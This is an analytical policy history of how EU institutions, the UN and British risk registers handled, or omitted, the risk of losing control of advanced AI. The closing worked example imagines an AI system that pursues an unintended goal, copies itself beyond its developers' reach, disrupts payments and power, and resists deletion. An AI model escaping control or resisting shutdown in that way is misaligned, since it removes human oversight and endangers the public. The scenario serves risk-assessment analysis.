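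The influence is hard to find in the Parliament's own resolutions. In February 2019, MEPs adopted one on industrial policy for AI and robotics by 572 votes to 54, according to the European Parliament's *Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). According to a summary from Parltrack, a site that follows the Parliament's work, MEPs described AI as a range of products from simple automation to general AI. This description includes general AI but not what might go wrong with it. Kaili, who had welcomed the workshop's speakers as STOA's chair, proposed many changes to the text. Parltrack's *89 Amendments of Eva KAILI related to 2018/2088(INI)* includes one on non-discrimination, due process and transparency, which are all problems of existing AI.

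In October 2020 the Parliament asked the Commission for a comprehensive framework of ethical principles and legal obligations for AI. The vote was 559 to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to Parltrack. The request resembles Metzinger's call for a European charter, but many other people had called for rules on AI by then, so the resemblance is not evidence that MEPs took the idea from him.

The Parliament's special committee on AI finished 18 months of inquiries in March 2022. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles, the committee thought public debate should focus on the technology's "enormous potential to complement humans". The systemic risks it warned of were risks to democracy from dominant technology companies. Five years after noting that AI might surpass human intellect, the Parliament was focused on competitiveness and fundamental rights.

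The division between present and speculative AI still has defenders. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argued in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a September position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that extreme positions about superintelligence undermine effective governance, although they said they took long-term risks seriously. By then EU law had begun to address both present and speculative AI. Since August 2025 the AI Act has placed duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, and its accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among the risks they should assess.

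## Strategic foresight in the EU institutions

The European Parliament's research service, whose staff organise STOA's studies, also works with the other EU institutions on foresight through the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), which publishes a report on global trends about every five years. Two European Commission bodies also wrote about the future of AI before 2023: the European Political Strategy Centre (EPSC), then the Commission president's in-house think tank, and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. ESPAS, the EPSC and the JRC all worried that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. ESPAS mentioned superintelligence in half a sentence in 2019, and did not name loss of control as an existential risk until after ChatGPT's release.

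### Three connected bodies

ESPAS began as a pilot project under the EU's 2010 budget to give the incoming presidents of the EU institutions a detailed appraisal of long-term trends for their five-year terms. Grajewski (2019), in *Global and regional trends [What Think Tanks are thinking]*, describes it as a framework for cooperation between the institutions' administrations. ESPAS has no power over policy, and its 2015 report carries a disclaimer that the findings do not bind the institutions involved.

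The EPSC served Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president from 2014 to 2019. The EPSC's head, Ann Mettler, also chaired ESPAS. EU Monitor's *ESPAS Annual Conference 2019, Brussels* (2019) lists the EPSC as the organiser of that year's ESPAS conference. The JRC's scientists supply the rest of the Commission with evidence. In 2024 Stephen Quest of the JRC chaired the ESPAS steering group, according to the acknowledgements in *Global Trends to 2040* (Noonan, Drozd and colleagues, 2024).

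These links helped ideas circulate, but they also make agreement between the three bodies weak evidence. For example, ESPAS's 2019 report reprinted an EPSC comparison of automation studies, whose estimates ranged from 14 per cent of jobs in OECD countries to 47 per cent of jobs in the United States.

### The ESPAS report of 2015

For ESPAS's *Global Trends to 2030* (2015), officials commissioned four studies from research institutes, including RAND Europe and Chatham House, and discussed the work at annual conferences. They sorted their findings into projections, uncertainties and "wild cards", which covered speculative matters and warnings of "improbable but deeply disruptive developments".

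The paper projected that autonomous decision-making would grow rapidly, and that robots, nanotechnology and AI together would replace people in repetitive production and even household services. By around 2025, self-teaching algorithms would let vehicles, small drones and humanoid robots operate by themselves. The paper also projected that AI would help institutions manage uncertainty and complexity.

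Their three wild cards for technology were a breakthrough in life expectancy, a major cyber-war, and a social or religious backlash. Loss of control of AI was not among them, though it would have fitted their definition of a wild card very well. They also described several "game-changers" in more detail, none of them about AI. These included a nuclear war that cools the climate and causes famine, and an influenza pandemic in which a vaccine would take five to six months to produce in quantity and up to half of essential services might be disrupted.

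The ESPAS report does include imaginative speculation. In a page of invented news from 2030, astronauts find living proto-bacteria on Mars and a distant planet loses its oxygen in less than three years. The page's closest reference to dangerous AI is a remark that "independent decision algorithms" had opened a new chapter in unconventional conflict. ESPAS dates the report to 25 March 2015, two months after the Future of Life Institute's open letter on AI, though most of the work must have been done earlier.

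### The EPSC and the JRC in 2018

The EPSC's March 2018 note *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* opens with a quotation from Stephen Hawking, who had said that AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, or the worst. In its summary of the note, reproduced by PubAffairs Bruxelles, the EPSC also warned that AI "used in bad faith" could lead to totalitarianism and war, endangering "the very survival of humankind itself".

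The EPSC attributed the last part of this to Hawking, but the phrase "bad faith" makes it a warning about misuse, and Hawking was at least as worried about loss of control. The difference matters for policy because the EPSC proposed good values as the answer to bad faith, and a developer with good values can still lose control of a system.

The EPSC made recommendations under four headings, none of which concerned human survival: building the right environment for AI, finding Europe's competitive advantage, developing talent and promoting a "human-centric" approach. It conceded that strict privacy rules could put Europe at a disadvantage against China, where personal data flowed more freely, but argued that citizens' wellbeing would become an advantage in the long run. It also wanted continuous monitoring of AI's effects on society because AI can magnify inequalities of power. Such monitoring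 might have caught some early signs of trouble.

Delft Design for Values' *The Age of AI; Towards a European Strategy for Human-Centric Machines* (2018) mentions a high-level hearing connected to the note. A month later the Commission adopted its first AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), which combined investment, preparation for economic change and an ethical framework. Its priorities are similar to the note's, but many people in Brussels shared them by then, so the timing does not establish that the EPSC influenced the strategy. Juncker also commissioned a study of AI and jobs from Michel Servoz, a senior official. SwissCore's *EPSC study* describes the study as broad and deep, with a focus on the economy, businesses and work.

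In December 2018 the JRC published a much longer work, *Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective* (Annoni, Benczur and colleagues, 2018). About twenty JRC scientists contributed, reviewing existing research by subject rather than building scenarios for a particular year. The introductory chapters cover the history of AI, recent developments in machine learning and social robots, and Europe's position in global competition. Later chapters cover ethics, law, education, the economy, cybersecurity, energy, data and computing. No chapter is about AGI or loss of control.

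The JRC's scientists expected AI to transform the economy and society rapidly, and thought that driverless vehicles and AI-supported diagnosis would soon be common. They noted China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, but argued that adopting AI ethically, securely and in line with European values mattered more for Europe than winning a race. They took a calmer view of competition than the EPSC, but did not address the possibility that other people's AI systems might endanger Europe even if Europeans used their own wisely.

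### Superintelligence in the ESPAS report of 2019

ESPAS gave its next report a lead author, Florence Gaub, deputy director of the EU's Institute for Security Studies. *Global Trends to 2030* (Gaub, 2019) drew on a year of consultation with EU officials, think tanks and academics. It divided the future into "mega-trends", which are almost impossible to change within a decade; "catalysts", which move faster; and "game-changers", which depend on people's decisions.

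Gaub classed climate change as a mega-trend and technology as a catalyst, which meant that it unfolded over six months to five years and was considered only up to 2025. That timescale suited smartphones and industrial robots, but AGI fitted neither category because it might take decades to arrive and then have permanent effects.

Under the heading "Technology will sprint ahead", Gaub wrote that machine intelligence was "beginning to rival human intelligence", but her forecasts were milder. She expected AI to replace people in repetitive work, with drivers, mail sorters and telephone operators among the worst affected, and to create new jobs. She thought the change would probably be gradual. She also reproduced a survey of more than 800 technology executives and experts, who on average expected a tipping point for AI in white-collar jobs in 2025 and in decision-making in 2026.

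Gaub then dismissed the film version of the catastrophic scenario, writing that the loss of jobs to robots "does not mean we are heading towards a world where robots dominate humans". She referred readers to the section on managing new technologies, but it contains no argument for this claim. It mentions a "primarily philosophical question about what it means to be human", then discusses Europe's need to catch up in research and patents. The closest it comes to discussing loss of control is a question about whether Europeans are equipped for "hyper-progress".

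Gaub returns to the subject in the last pages, which contrast two versions of 2030. If Europe acts, people "steer artificial intelligence in support of their well-being", and an international agreement keeps humans in charge of lethal decisions. If it does not, robots kill indiscriminately in war, and "the unchecked evolution of superintelligence replaces human intelligence". Big data also undermines democracy and "even free will", after which the text moves straight on to unemployment.

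Taken literally, the clause on superintelligence describes one of the largest events in history and places it 11 years ahead. The US National Intelligence Council included nothing comparable in its five scenarios two years later. But Gaub did not explain what it would mean for superintelligence to replace human intelligence, how this could happen by 2030, or which action would prevent it. She also warned that the two scenarios were extremes and that reality would probably lie between them, so a reader could reasonably treat the clause as rhetoric.

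Gaub argued that successful foresight "promotes action" rather than terrifying people. She advised against a catastrophic tone because, in her view, the worse the news, the less likely people are to act on it, which she called the "Cassandra Curse". Pictures of dying cancer patients, for example, had not stopped people from smoking.

This is a reasonable principle for a writer who wants busy officials to act, but she did not apply it to every danger. In her chapter on climate change, she wrote that warming beyond 1.5 degrees could at worst lead to "the extinction of humankind altogether", then followed the warning with targets for renewable energy, changes in diet and diplomacy with other large emitters. She could have done the same for superintelligence by asking for alignment research or for someone to monitor progress. The Cassandra Curse is a reason to pair a frightening forecast with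 a practical step, not to leave out the forecast.

### Resilience and the Strategic Foresight Reports

In her optimistic scenario, Gaub imagined European leaders with "an institutionalised foresight capacity". They soon had one under Ursula von der Leyen. When she became Commission president in December 2019, she made a vice-president, Maroš Šefčovič, responsible for foresight and replaced the EPSC with a new advisory service. From 2020 the Commission published a Strategic Foresight Report each year.

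| Year | Theme | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Resilience after the first wave of COVID-19 | Part of the digital transition, to be developed in line with European values |
| 2021 | The EU's "capacity and freedom to act" up to 2050 | A technology in which Europe needs more capacity of its own |
| 2022 | Combining the green and digital transitions | A tool for cutting emissions, and a user of energy |

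In 2020, the Commission defined resilience as the ability to withstand and cope with challenges and to "undergo transitions in a sustainable, fair, and democratic manner". It considered four dimensions: social and economic, geopolitical, green, and digital. Officials then developed dashboards of indicators to compare member states' strengths and weaknesses.

This idea of resilience is broader than an emergency planner's. A country with good digital skills and fast broadband could score well without any plan for a dangerous AI system. Indicators also need existing data, and there was no data series for the likelihood of losing control of AI. General resilience would still help in some AI emergencies, such as an attack on hospitals or the electricity supply. It would be less useful against a system that people could not switch off, because resilience depends on a society having the chance to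 recover.

In 2021 the Commission set out ten areas for action, including stronger capacity in data management, AI and other advanced technologies. Other areas included raw materials, energy, defence and resilient institutions. The 2022 report concentrated on how digital technology could help reduce emissions from energy, transport, industry, buildings and farming. Neither set of priorities included AGI or loss of control.

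The reports were better placed to influence policy than anything ESPAS or STOA produced. The Commission said they would inform its annual work programme, which lists the measures it plans to propose in the coming year. In 2021 it also added strategic foresight to its guidance for officials who assess the likely effects of new legislation. The commitment to "inform" the programme was weak, and no rule required a proposal in response to each finding. But a danger named in a foresight report had a realistic chance of reaching the people who write laws, so it mattered that this one was missing.

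### The disaster-risk overviews

The Commission also compiles an EU-wide overview of disaster risks, with scientific support from the JRC. Since 2013, EU law has required member states to assess their risks and regularly send the Commission a summary. Officials combine these summaries with other research to identify risks that several countries share or that could cross borders.

The 2017 and 2020 overviews covered floods, extreme weather, forest fires, earthquakes, epidemics, and industrial and nuclear accidents, as well as deliberate threats such as terrorism and cyberattacks. Neither listed AI as a separate risk.

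An overview based largely on national assessments will tend to omit whatever national planners have omitted. The JRC could in principle have corrected for this, since it had scientists working on both AI and disasters. But its 2018 volume treated AI as a subject for economic, social and digital policy, and its disaster specialists worked from hazards that civil protection agencies already recognised.

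### Why competitiveness, autonomy and values came first

The foresight writers were fairly open about their priorities. Gaub wrote that decision-makers should focus on "those elements of the future they can shape", and she selected global trends by how much they mattered to Europe. The EU can fund research, set rules for its market and negotiate trade agreements, but its member states remain mainly responsible for defence and national security. The EU therefore seemed able to address a shortage of AI researchers but not a superintelligence built in California.

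They also thought Europe had to be good at AI to influence it. Gaub warned that if Europe failed to respond to new technologies, "others will, in different ways". On this view, Europe needs to be competitive to protect its values, because a region that imports its technology may have to accept the values built into it. The argument has since become stronger. ESPAS later estimated that close to 95 per cent of the world's commercially available AI capacity was in the United States and China.

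The ESPAS format probably reinforced these preferences. Its staff wrote for several institutions at once, all of which could agree that Europe should invest more and protect democracy. The reports also served leaders with five-year terms. Gaub proposed judging her report by "the extent of the action it generated" rather than its accuracy. That standard favours forecasts that match a policy somebody is ready to adopt. Centre for Future Generations' *Future-Proofing Europe* credits the 2019 report with highlighting climate challenges before von der Leyen put the Green Deal at the centre of her agenda, which would count as success by Gaub's standard.

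The argument from limited powers is weaker than it looks, because the EU's greatest strength is regulating products sold in its market, including foreign ones. It later used this power in the AI Act, and it could have considered such rules earlier if its foresight staff had raised the danger of losing control of AI. They would only have needed to describe this as a problem of market regulation, an area in which Gaub herself called Europe a potential leader.

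### Foresight after ChatGPT

ESPAS published its next global trends report in April 2024. EPRS (2024), the Parliament's research service, describes it as the work of nine institutions and bodies, which analysed trends in ten policy areas up to 2040. Its two main themes were fragmentation and the connections between sectors. According to the report, AI could be the biggest technological disruptor for Europe since the Second World War, a much stronger forecast than Gaub's, which was for gradual change in employment. Šefčovič (2024) said in *EVP Šefčovič speech on the ESPAS Global Trends Report* that he had just shared the report with his fellow commissioners.

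ESPAS's later paper *Artificial intelligence, quantum and cybersecurity by 2040*, which cites EU strategies from October 2025, breaks most clearly with earlier work. It lists among the risks "the existential one for humanity, of losing control over technology" once AI is more capable than the brightest people. It distinguishes AGI from superintelligence and reports that some experts expect AGI within two to three years, while others expect it in a decade or later. Besides the usual literature review, workshop and interviews, its research included putting questions to AI models managed by the JRC.

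The paper discusses the danger briefly. It cites warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, and the *International AI Safety Report*, and mentions the 2023 appeal to pause the development of more powerful models. This passage falls between a paragraph on errors in AI output and one on disinformation. The paper's summary of strategic issues for the EU starts with skills and investment, then covers autonomy, regulation and better risk assessment. It does not list control of superintelligence as a separate issue, although the paper calls the loss of that control an existential risk.

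Their advice that Europe secure first-mover advantages is also in tension with a warning they report, that strong competition may lead companies to give risk management a lower priority. A European laboratory might be more careful than its rivals, but its entry could also make the race harder to slow down. PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute, argues in *A Br(AI)ghter Future for the EU* (2026) that the EU's 2025 strategy largely copied the American model by concentrating on computing infrastructure and the pursuit of AGI, which thus became a goal of EU policy as well as a danger.

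In December 2025, Negele, Juijn and colleagues judged in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* that AGI, which they defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. The Centre for Future Generations, which co-wrote the study with RAND Europe and others, wanted the Commission's president to order an "AGI Preparedness Report" with the political authority of Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness.

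## The United Nations, from UNICRI to Our Common Agenda

In October 2015, a year before the White House reports, Nick Bostrom told diplomats at the United Nations in New York that controlling a superintelligent machine was an unsolved problem. One of his hosts, the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), later opened the UN's first centre for AI and then focused it on policing and crime. The UN's technology plans of the next five years almost entirely left out the danger Bostrom described. In 2021 Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to prepare for existential risks but did not name AI among them.

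### The New York event of 2015

Georgia's UN mission and UNICRI organised the 7 October event mainly to discuss national plans for managing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) materials. About 130 people from more than 65 countries attended. The speakers on AI were Bostrom and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

According to Gizmodo, Bostrom said that the obvious ways of controlling a superintelligence fail on closer examination, and that researchers would need a working method before anyone built such a system. He recommended founding a research field on the problem, recruiting leading mathematicians and computer scientists to it, and having safety researchers work closely with developers. He also wanted every long-range AI project to adopt the principle that superintelligence should serve all of humanity, not only individuals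 or companies.

The Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015) quotes Bostrom's argument that "all the really big existential risks" come from human activity. People have a record of surviving earthquakes, plagues and asteroid strikes, but not technologies that do not exist yet. That record is a good reason to worry less about natural disasters, though it is not evidence either way about superintelligence, for which Bostrom relied on the control problem.

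His recommendations were mainly for researchers and their funders. He did not recommend a treaty or any action by a UN body.

UNICRI's own account of the day, in *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), warns that terrorists might use autonomous systems to deliver CBRN materials. It quotes the institute's director, Cindy Smith, on the duty to prevent "the deliberate misuse of new breakthroughs". The document does not name Bostrom or Tegmark, or mention superintelligence. A year earlier, Tegmark, Stephen Hawking and two other scientists had written that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on whether it can be controlled at all. UNICRI's account covers only the short-term problem.

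### UNICRI's turn to crime and policing

Smith announced the new centre in September 2016. UNICRI gave it the broad aim of improving understanding of the "risk-benefit duality" of AI and robotics. That November Irakli Beridze, a senior adviser at the institute who later headed the centre, gave a talk in The Hague. His slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the United Nations* (Beridze, 2016), cover military robots, AI for small farmers, forecasts of disease outbreaks and drones seen over French nuclear plants. One slide is headed "An Existential Risk?", and the next covers the international legal framework.

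The centre's remit was still broad when UNICRI signed an agreement with the Netherlands on 7 September 2017 to open it in The Hague. In its announcement, UNICRI (2017) listed health, education, energy and the environment among the areas AI would benefit, along with crime prevention and security.

The centre's focus had narrowed by the time UNICRI wrote *Centre on Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, an undated page that postdates the agreement. The page describes the centre as studying AI "from the perspective of crime and security" and lists INTERPOL, the international police organisation, first among its partners. The centre and INTERPOL held a global meeting on AI for law enforcement in Singapore in July 2018, so the focus probably narrowed within ten months of the agreement. UNICRI's *High-Level Event* (2019) describes a follow-up at UN headquarters in April 2019 on crime, terrorism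 and security. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, UNICRI (2022) marked the centre's fifth anniversary by describing its work on AI in justice and security and on misuse by malicious actors.

UNICRI explained this focus by saying that there was no dedicated international discussion of AI's risks and benefits for law enforcement and national security. The focus also fit the institute's mandate, and its staff had been writing about terrorist misuse since 2015. The period when it took an interest in subjects ranging from farming to human survival was therefore the unusual one for a crime institute.

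The narrower remit still covered some large-scale harms. UNICRI worried that automation might put many people out of work, and that this could lead to mass migration and more crime, especially in developing countries. Before the centre opened, IBTimes UK had reported UNICRI's concerns under the headline *Robots and artificial intelligence could destabilise the world, warns UN research institute*. But a centre that helps police forces use AI, and stop criminals from using it, has little reason to study a system that nobody controls. No other UN agency's mandate covered that problem either.

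### The technology plans of 2018 to 2020

Diplomat Magazine reports that in 2018 Guterres told the General Assembly that the risks of technology in general were an "epochal challenge", alongside climate change. His *Strategy on New Technologies*, published that September, was a more modest internal plan for using technologies such as AI to speed up work on the UN's development goals, and for encouraging those technologies' "alignment with the values enshrined in the UN Charter". In it, Guterres made four commitments, on the UN's own skills, public dialogue, support for negotiations about rules, and help for governments. None was about AGI or loss of control, and "alignment" here referred to law and policy, not the engineering problem of value alignment.

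The High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which Guterres appointed and Melinda Gates and Jack Ma chaired, came a little closer to the subject. In *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (June 2019), the panel called for autonomous systems whose decisions people can explain, with audits and certification to check them against engineering and ethical standards. It also wrote that "life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines". This rule limits the powers people should hand over but does not cover a system that takes powers nobody gave it. The audits the panel wanted might help to detect such a system.

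In his *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (June 2020), Guterres responded to the panel by promising an advisory body to promote AI that was "trustworthy, human-rights based, safe and sustainable". "Safe" could have included protection against loss of control, but he did not say whether it did. He did not appoint the body until October 2023, more than three years later and nearly a year after ChatGPT's release.

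### Boyd and Wilson's count

The New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, examined how often documents in the UN Digital Library mentioned existential risks. They found 97 mentions, of which 67, or 69 per cent, concerned nuclear war. That left 30 for every other danger, including AI, and for existential risk in general. Boyd and Wilson thought this attention inadequate and urged member states to address AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes as they already addressed nuclear weapons and near-Earth objects.

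The count is good evidence that AI was marginal when the UN discussed human survival. Even if all 30 other mentions had been about AI, there would have been more than twice as many mentions of nuclear war.

It is weaker evidence about what the UN was doing, because whether officials call a danger existential doesn't reliably show how much they are working on it. Nuclear weapons also have treaties and permanent disarmament bodies, which produce documents every year whether or not the danger has grown. With only 97 mentions in the whole archive, a single long report could change the proportions.

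### Existential risk in Our Common Agenda

Member states marked the UN's 75th anniversary by asking Guterres for recommendations on present and future challenges. He responded in September 2021 with *Our Common Agenda*, written during the pandemic, in which he warned that COVID-19 "may pale in comparison to future challenges" if governments did not learn from their failures.

Guterres said that nuclear weapons had given humanity the power to cause its own extinction. Further technological advances, climate change and the rise in diseases that spread from animals now meant that "extreme, global catastrophic or even existential risks" came from several connected sources. He wanted the UN to define these risks better, but thought governments should act before definitions were agreed. He cited the precautionary principle from environmental law and argued that preparing costs far less than failing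 to prepare. The US National Intelligence Council had also favoured planning for such risks earlier that year, but Guterres proposed institutions to do it.

His list of possible next disasters consisted of another pandemic, a new war, a biological attack, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, a nuclear event, a fast-moving environmental disaster, and "technological or scientific developments gone awry" for lack of effective rules. The last item could include a loss of control of AI, but also a laboratory leak. The Millennium Project's *200 leaders call for new UN Office to coordinate global research* (2021), an open letter to Guterres that June, had been more specific, giving "advanced artificial intelligence growing beyond human control" as its first example of a threat to human survival.

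In other parts of *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres treated AI as a subject for regulation. He called for international limits on lethal autonomous weapons and suggested that a Global Digital Compact could promote the regulation of AI so that it was "aligned with shared global values". He did not connect these passages with the one on extinction.

He may have been vague on purpose, because he wanted new preparations to be "agnostic as to the type of crisis". There is a good case for this, since nobody knows which disaster will come next and many disasters require the same things, such as money, transport and a way to get leaders talking. It also avoids a dispute among 193 member states over which risks to name. But general preparations, like the EU's resilience measures, would help little against a system that people could not switch off. Reducing that danger requires safety research and limits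 on development beforehand, and nobody can ask for those without naming AI.

### What became of the proposals

Guterres made four proposals that could have given long-term AI risk a place in the UN's work.

| Proposal in 2021 | Intended role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report | Report on major risks to member states every five years | First edition released in 2025, as the Global Risk Report |
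| Futures Lab | Connect foresight experts and help governments plan for catastrophic risks | Set up; it wrote the scenarios for the risk report |
| Emergency Platform | Bring leaders together automatically in a large enough crisis of any kind | Replaced by a promise of internal procedures for "complex global shocks" |
| Special Envoy for Future Generations | Represent people born over the coming century | Acknowledged by governments, but still unfilled in 2025 |

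The proposals that needed only staff time made the most progress, because the UN could write a report and run a laboratory without asking governments to give up any freedom of action. The Emergency Platform was more demanding. Guterres wanted it to include national leaders, international lenders, companies and researchers, and to be tested in regular exercises. Governments took up the idea of a better response to global shocks in the Pact for the Future, which they adopted in September 2024. The UN then undertook to finish its own operating procedures by December 2025. These may speed up the work of its agencies, but they fall well short of a system that automatically convenes heads of government.

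The envoy would have had a natural interest in extinction, since Guterres expected 10.9 billion people to be born this century. According to Our Future Agenda's summary, *Declaration on Future Generations*, the text that governments adopted with the Pact recognises the proposal for an envoy and sets a review for 2028. After the UN began its 2025 reform programme, the School of International Futures (SOIF), a non-profit, was still asking for an appointment in *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, though it conceded that this was a bad time for new posts.

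The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) did connect AI directly with existential risk. Its *Thematic Study* on biotechnology and AI concluded that technology was making a global worst case more likely. It also argued that existential risk falls within the Sendai Framework, the 2015 agreement under which governments already plan for disasters. If so, they could include AI in those plans without negotiating a new agreement.

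### AI in the Global Risk Report

The United Nations' first Global Risk Report (2024) is dated by the year its data were collected, but it was released in July 2025, according to the International Environment Forum's *UN Global Risk Report 2024* (2025). Officials and outside researchers started with more than 100 risks from over 40 existing reports and cut them to 28. They then surveyed governments, companies, campaign groups and risk experts between February and May 2024, and kept 1,111 responses, 83 of them from member states. Almost half the respondents came from Europe and North America.

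The survey combined AI with other "frontier technologies" in a single item, which ranked 17th out of 28 for importance, a measure based on likelihood and severity. It scored 31.0, while inaction on climate change ranked first with 37.2. The exact rank means little, because only about two points separated 11th place from 21st. The item reached the top ten in East and South-East Asia, and in North Africa and Western Asia.

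AI ranked higher when the survey asked about timing. Forty-two per cent of respondents expected it to do significant harm to a large part of humanity between 2025 and 2031, a larger share than for any other risk in that period. IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, led its summary of the report with this result. But respondents could choose only one period for each risk, and 84 per cent placed disinformation in the present. The result shows that respondents expected serious harm from AI to start soon, not that they considered it the gravest danger of those years.

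Respondents also rated how well international institutions could identify, reduce and mitigate each risk, on a scale from one to seven. AI averaged 4.1, slightly below the overall average of 4.3. That placed it among 11 "Global Vulnerabilities", the UN's term for important risks with poor preparation.

It is hard to tell how many respondents had loss of control in mind. The UN defined the item as harm from progress in AI, "whether intentional or unintentional", and gave inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples. The definition allows for other harms, but someone who read it quickly would have thought of the problems that had followed ChatGPT's release. AI does not cause the disaster in any of the four scenarios for the years to 2050, and the same is true of *Global Trends 2040*. Each of the UN's scenarios features one risk: natural hazards, disinformation, a pandemic or a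 collapse of cybersecurity. AI helps countries to monitor the environment in the worst scenario and is "safely integrated" into the economy in the best.

Guterres had proposed a risk report every five years, which would have been too slow for AI. GPT-3 and ChatGPT both appeared within five years of the 2018 strategy that preceded the roadmap. He promised in the report's first edition that a second would follow by December 2026.

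### The scientific panel and the dialogue

The advisory body that Guterres appointed in 2023 recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue. Governments committed to both in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted with the Pact, and the General Assembly established them in August 2025. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, although the United States voted against.

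The panel's task is to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Before 2023, the UN had no body whose job was to follow the evidence on AI, though governments can still ignore the panel's findings. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. It limited both the panel and the dialogue to non-military AI, so neither covers the autonomous weapons that Guterres had wanted to restrict in 2021.

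## National risk registers that left AI out

National risk registers are more useful to emergency planners than UN reports because planners work directly from them. The British government published seven editions of its National Risk Register (NRR) between 2008 and 2020. Officials did not score AI as a risk in any of them, and in 2020 they listed it among the long-term trends that would change the economy and work. Most other countries' assessments also left AI out. British officials had excluded distant dangers and gradual trends in general, so the omission does not show that they had judged AI safe.

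### How British officials assess a risk

Until 2019 the classified list behind the NRR was the National Risk Assessment, which covered civil emergencies, while a separate NSRA informed the government's security strategy. Officials then merged the two into a single NSRA. They describe the method in HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2020):

1. Officials ask experts inside and outside government for events that could plausibly happen in the next two years and cause significant harm.
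2. The department that owns a risk writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. This is the worst version it finds plausible after discounting highly unlikely ones.
3. The department estimates the scenario's likelihood. For accidents and natural hazards it uses data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, officials weigh the attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of their targets.
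4. Officials score seven kinds of harm from 0 to 5, including deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services, and combine the scores.
5. They plot the result on a matrix of likelihood and impact, in which each column is about five times as likely as the one before.

Panels of outside experts review the scenarios and scores. A lead department then takes charge of planning for the risk and coordinates central government's response if it happens. Councils and emergency services use the classified assessment to draw up local plans.

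The impact scale in the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) gives the top score for fatalities to any scenario that kills more than 1,000 people, so one that killed everybody in the country would score the same. This hardly matters for floods or train crashes, but it means the risk matrix cannot distinguish a national disaster from an existential one.

Officials looked five years ahead in every edition up to 2017 and two years ahead in 2020. In 2023 they returned to five years for accidents and natural hazards but kept two for attacks. The 2020 edition included only risks that were plausible within two years, but its matrix showed how likely each was to happen in the next year.

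In 2012 the Government Office for Science published the *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks*, in which scientists led by the chief scientific adviser, John Beddington, advised the government on how to avoid being surprised by rare disasters. The review recommended that departments consult more outside experts, submit the national assessment to stronger scientific scrutiny and learn from near misses. The panels that now challenge each department's scores fit this advice. But better scrutiny improves the assessment of risks that somebody has already proposed, and it would not add a danger excluded by the five-year horizon, which stayed in place.

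### What appears in the editions from 2008 to 2020

The collection page for the UK Government's *National Risk Register (NRR) of Civil Emergencies* (2013) lists editions from 2008, 2010, 2012, 2013, 2015 and 2017, and a seventh followed in 2020. Their risk matrices cover subjects such as pandemics, floods, severe weather, industrial accidents, terrorism and cyberattacks, but none of them includes AI.

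One reason for leaving AI out is explicit in the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2013), which says the assessment did not include "longer-term trends such as technological advances or climate change". Officials considered each year how such trends affected the listed emergencies, but left the trends themselves to the separate NSRA. They also excluded risks likely to materialise only after five years.

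In 2012 and 2013 the UK government's classified risk assessment contained about 80 types of event, and about 40 more were on a reserve list because experts thought they might qualify later. The government did not publish the reserve list, so AI may have been on it. In 2013 the Cabinet Office gave three examples of excluded risks: asteroid strikes, large earthquakes in the UK and plant diseases.

New risks tended to enter the register after a similar event had happened. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2012) added volcanic eruptions, two years after ash from Iceland had disrupted Britain, and severe space weather, based on a solar storm of 1859. Officials added wildfires in 2013, using a forest fire near Bracknell two years earlier as the example. By 2017 the entries on individual risks had a standard heading, "Has this happened before?"

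Precedent helped a risk get into the register but was not essential. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2010) left a terrorist nuclear device off its matrix, noting that such an attack had no historical precedent. The 2012 edition included "catastrophic terrorist attacks" and described the chance of terrorists obtaining a working nuclear device as "low but not negligible". Including the risk was easier because nuclear weapons already existed and intelligence agencies could study the people who wanted them.

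Officials also knew that their list might become outdated. They wrote in the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017) that long-term trends could in time produce "completely new risks", but repeated that a trend was not itself a civil emergency.

The 2020 edition discusses AI in a section on long-term trends, which officials did not score. They wrote that advances such as AI and quantum technologies "will see shifts in how our economy functions" and in how people work. They said much of this might be beneficial, but people should remain aware of the changes and work through their implications, and they referred readers to the government's technology innovation strategy. The passage describes slow economic disruption and does not identify anything for planners to prepare for.

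In the same edition, officials made an exception to the rule against gradual dangers by plotting antimicrobial resistance on the matrix, although it builds up over decades. They had a count of deaths, a five-year action plan and a health service that already dealt with the problem, but AI had no comparable record in 2020.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical scenario, a company trains an AI system that can copy itself to other computers. The system pursues a goal its developers did not intend, spreads beyond their reach, and disrupts British payments and electricity while resisting attempts to delete it. The table shows how the rules officials used for the 2019 assessment apply to this scenario.

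| Test | What it required | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal definition | Serious damage to people, the environment or security | Pass, because the law mentions disruption to money and energy |
| Timing | Plausible within two years | Fail, because no existing system could do this |
| Owner | A department to write the scenario | Uncertain, because AI, cyber security and energy had different owners |
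| Worst case | No highly unlikely versions | Human extinction drops out, leaving a severe digital failure |
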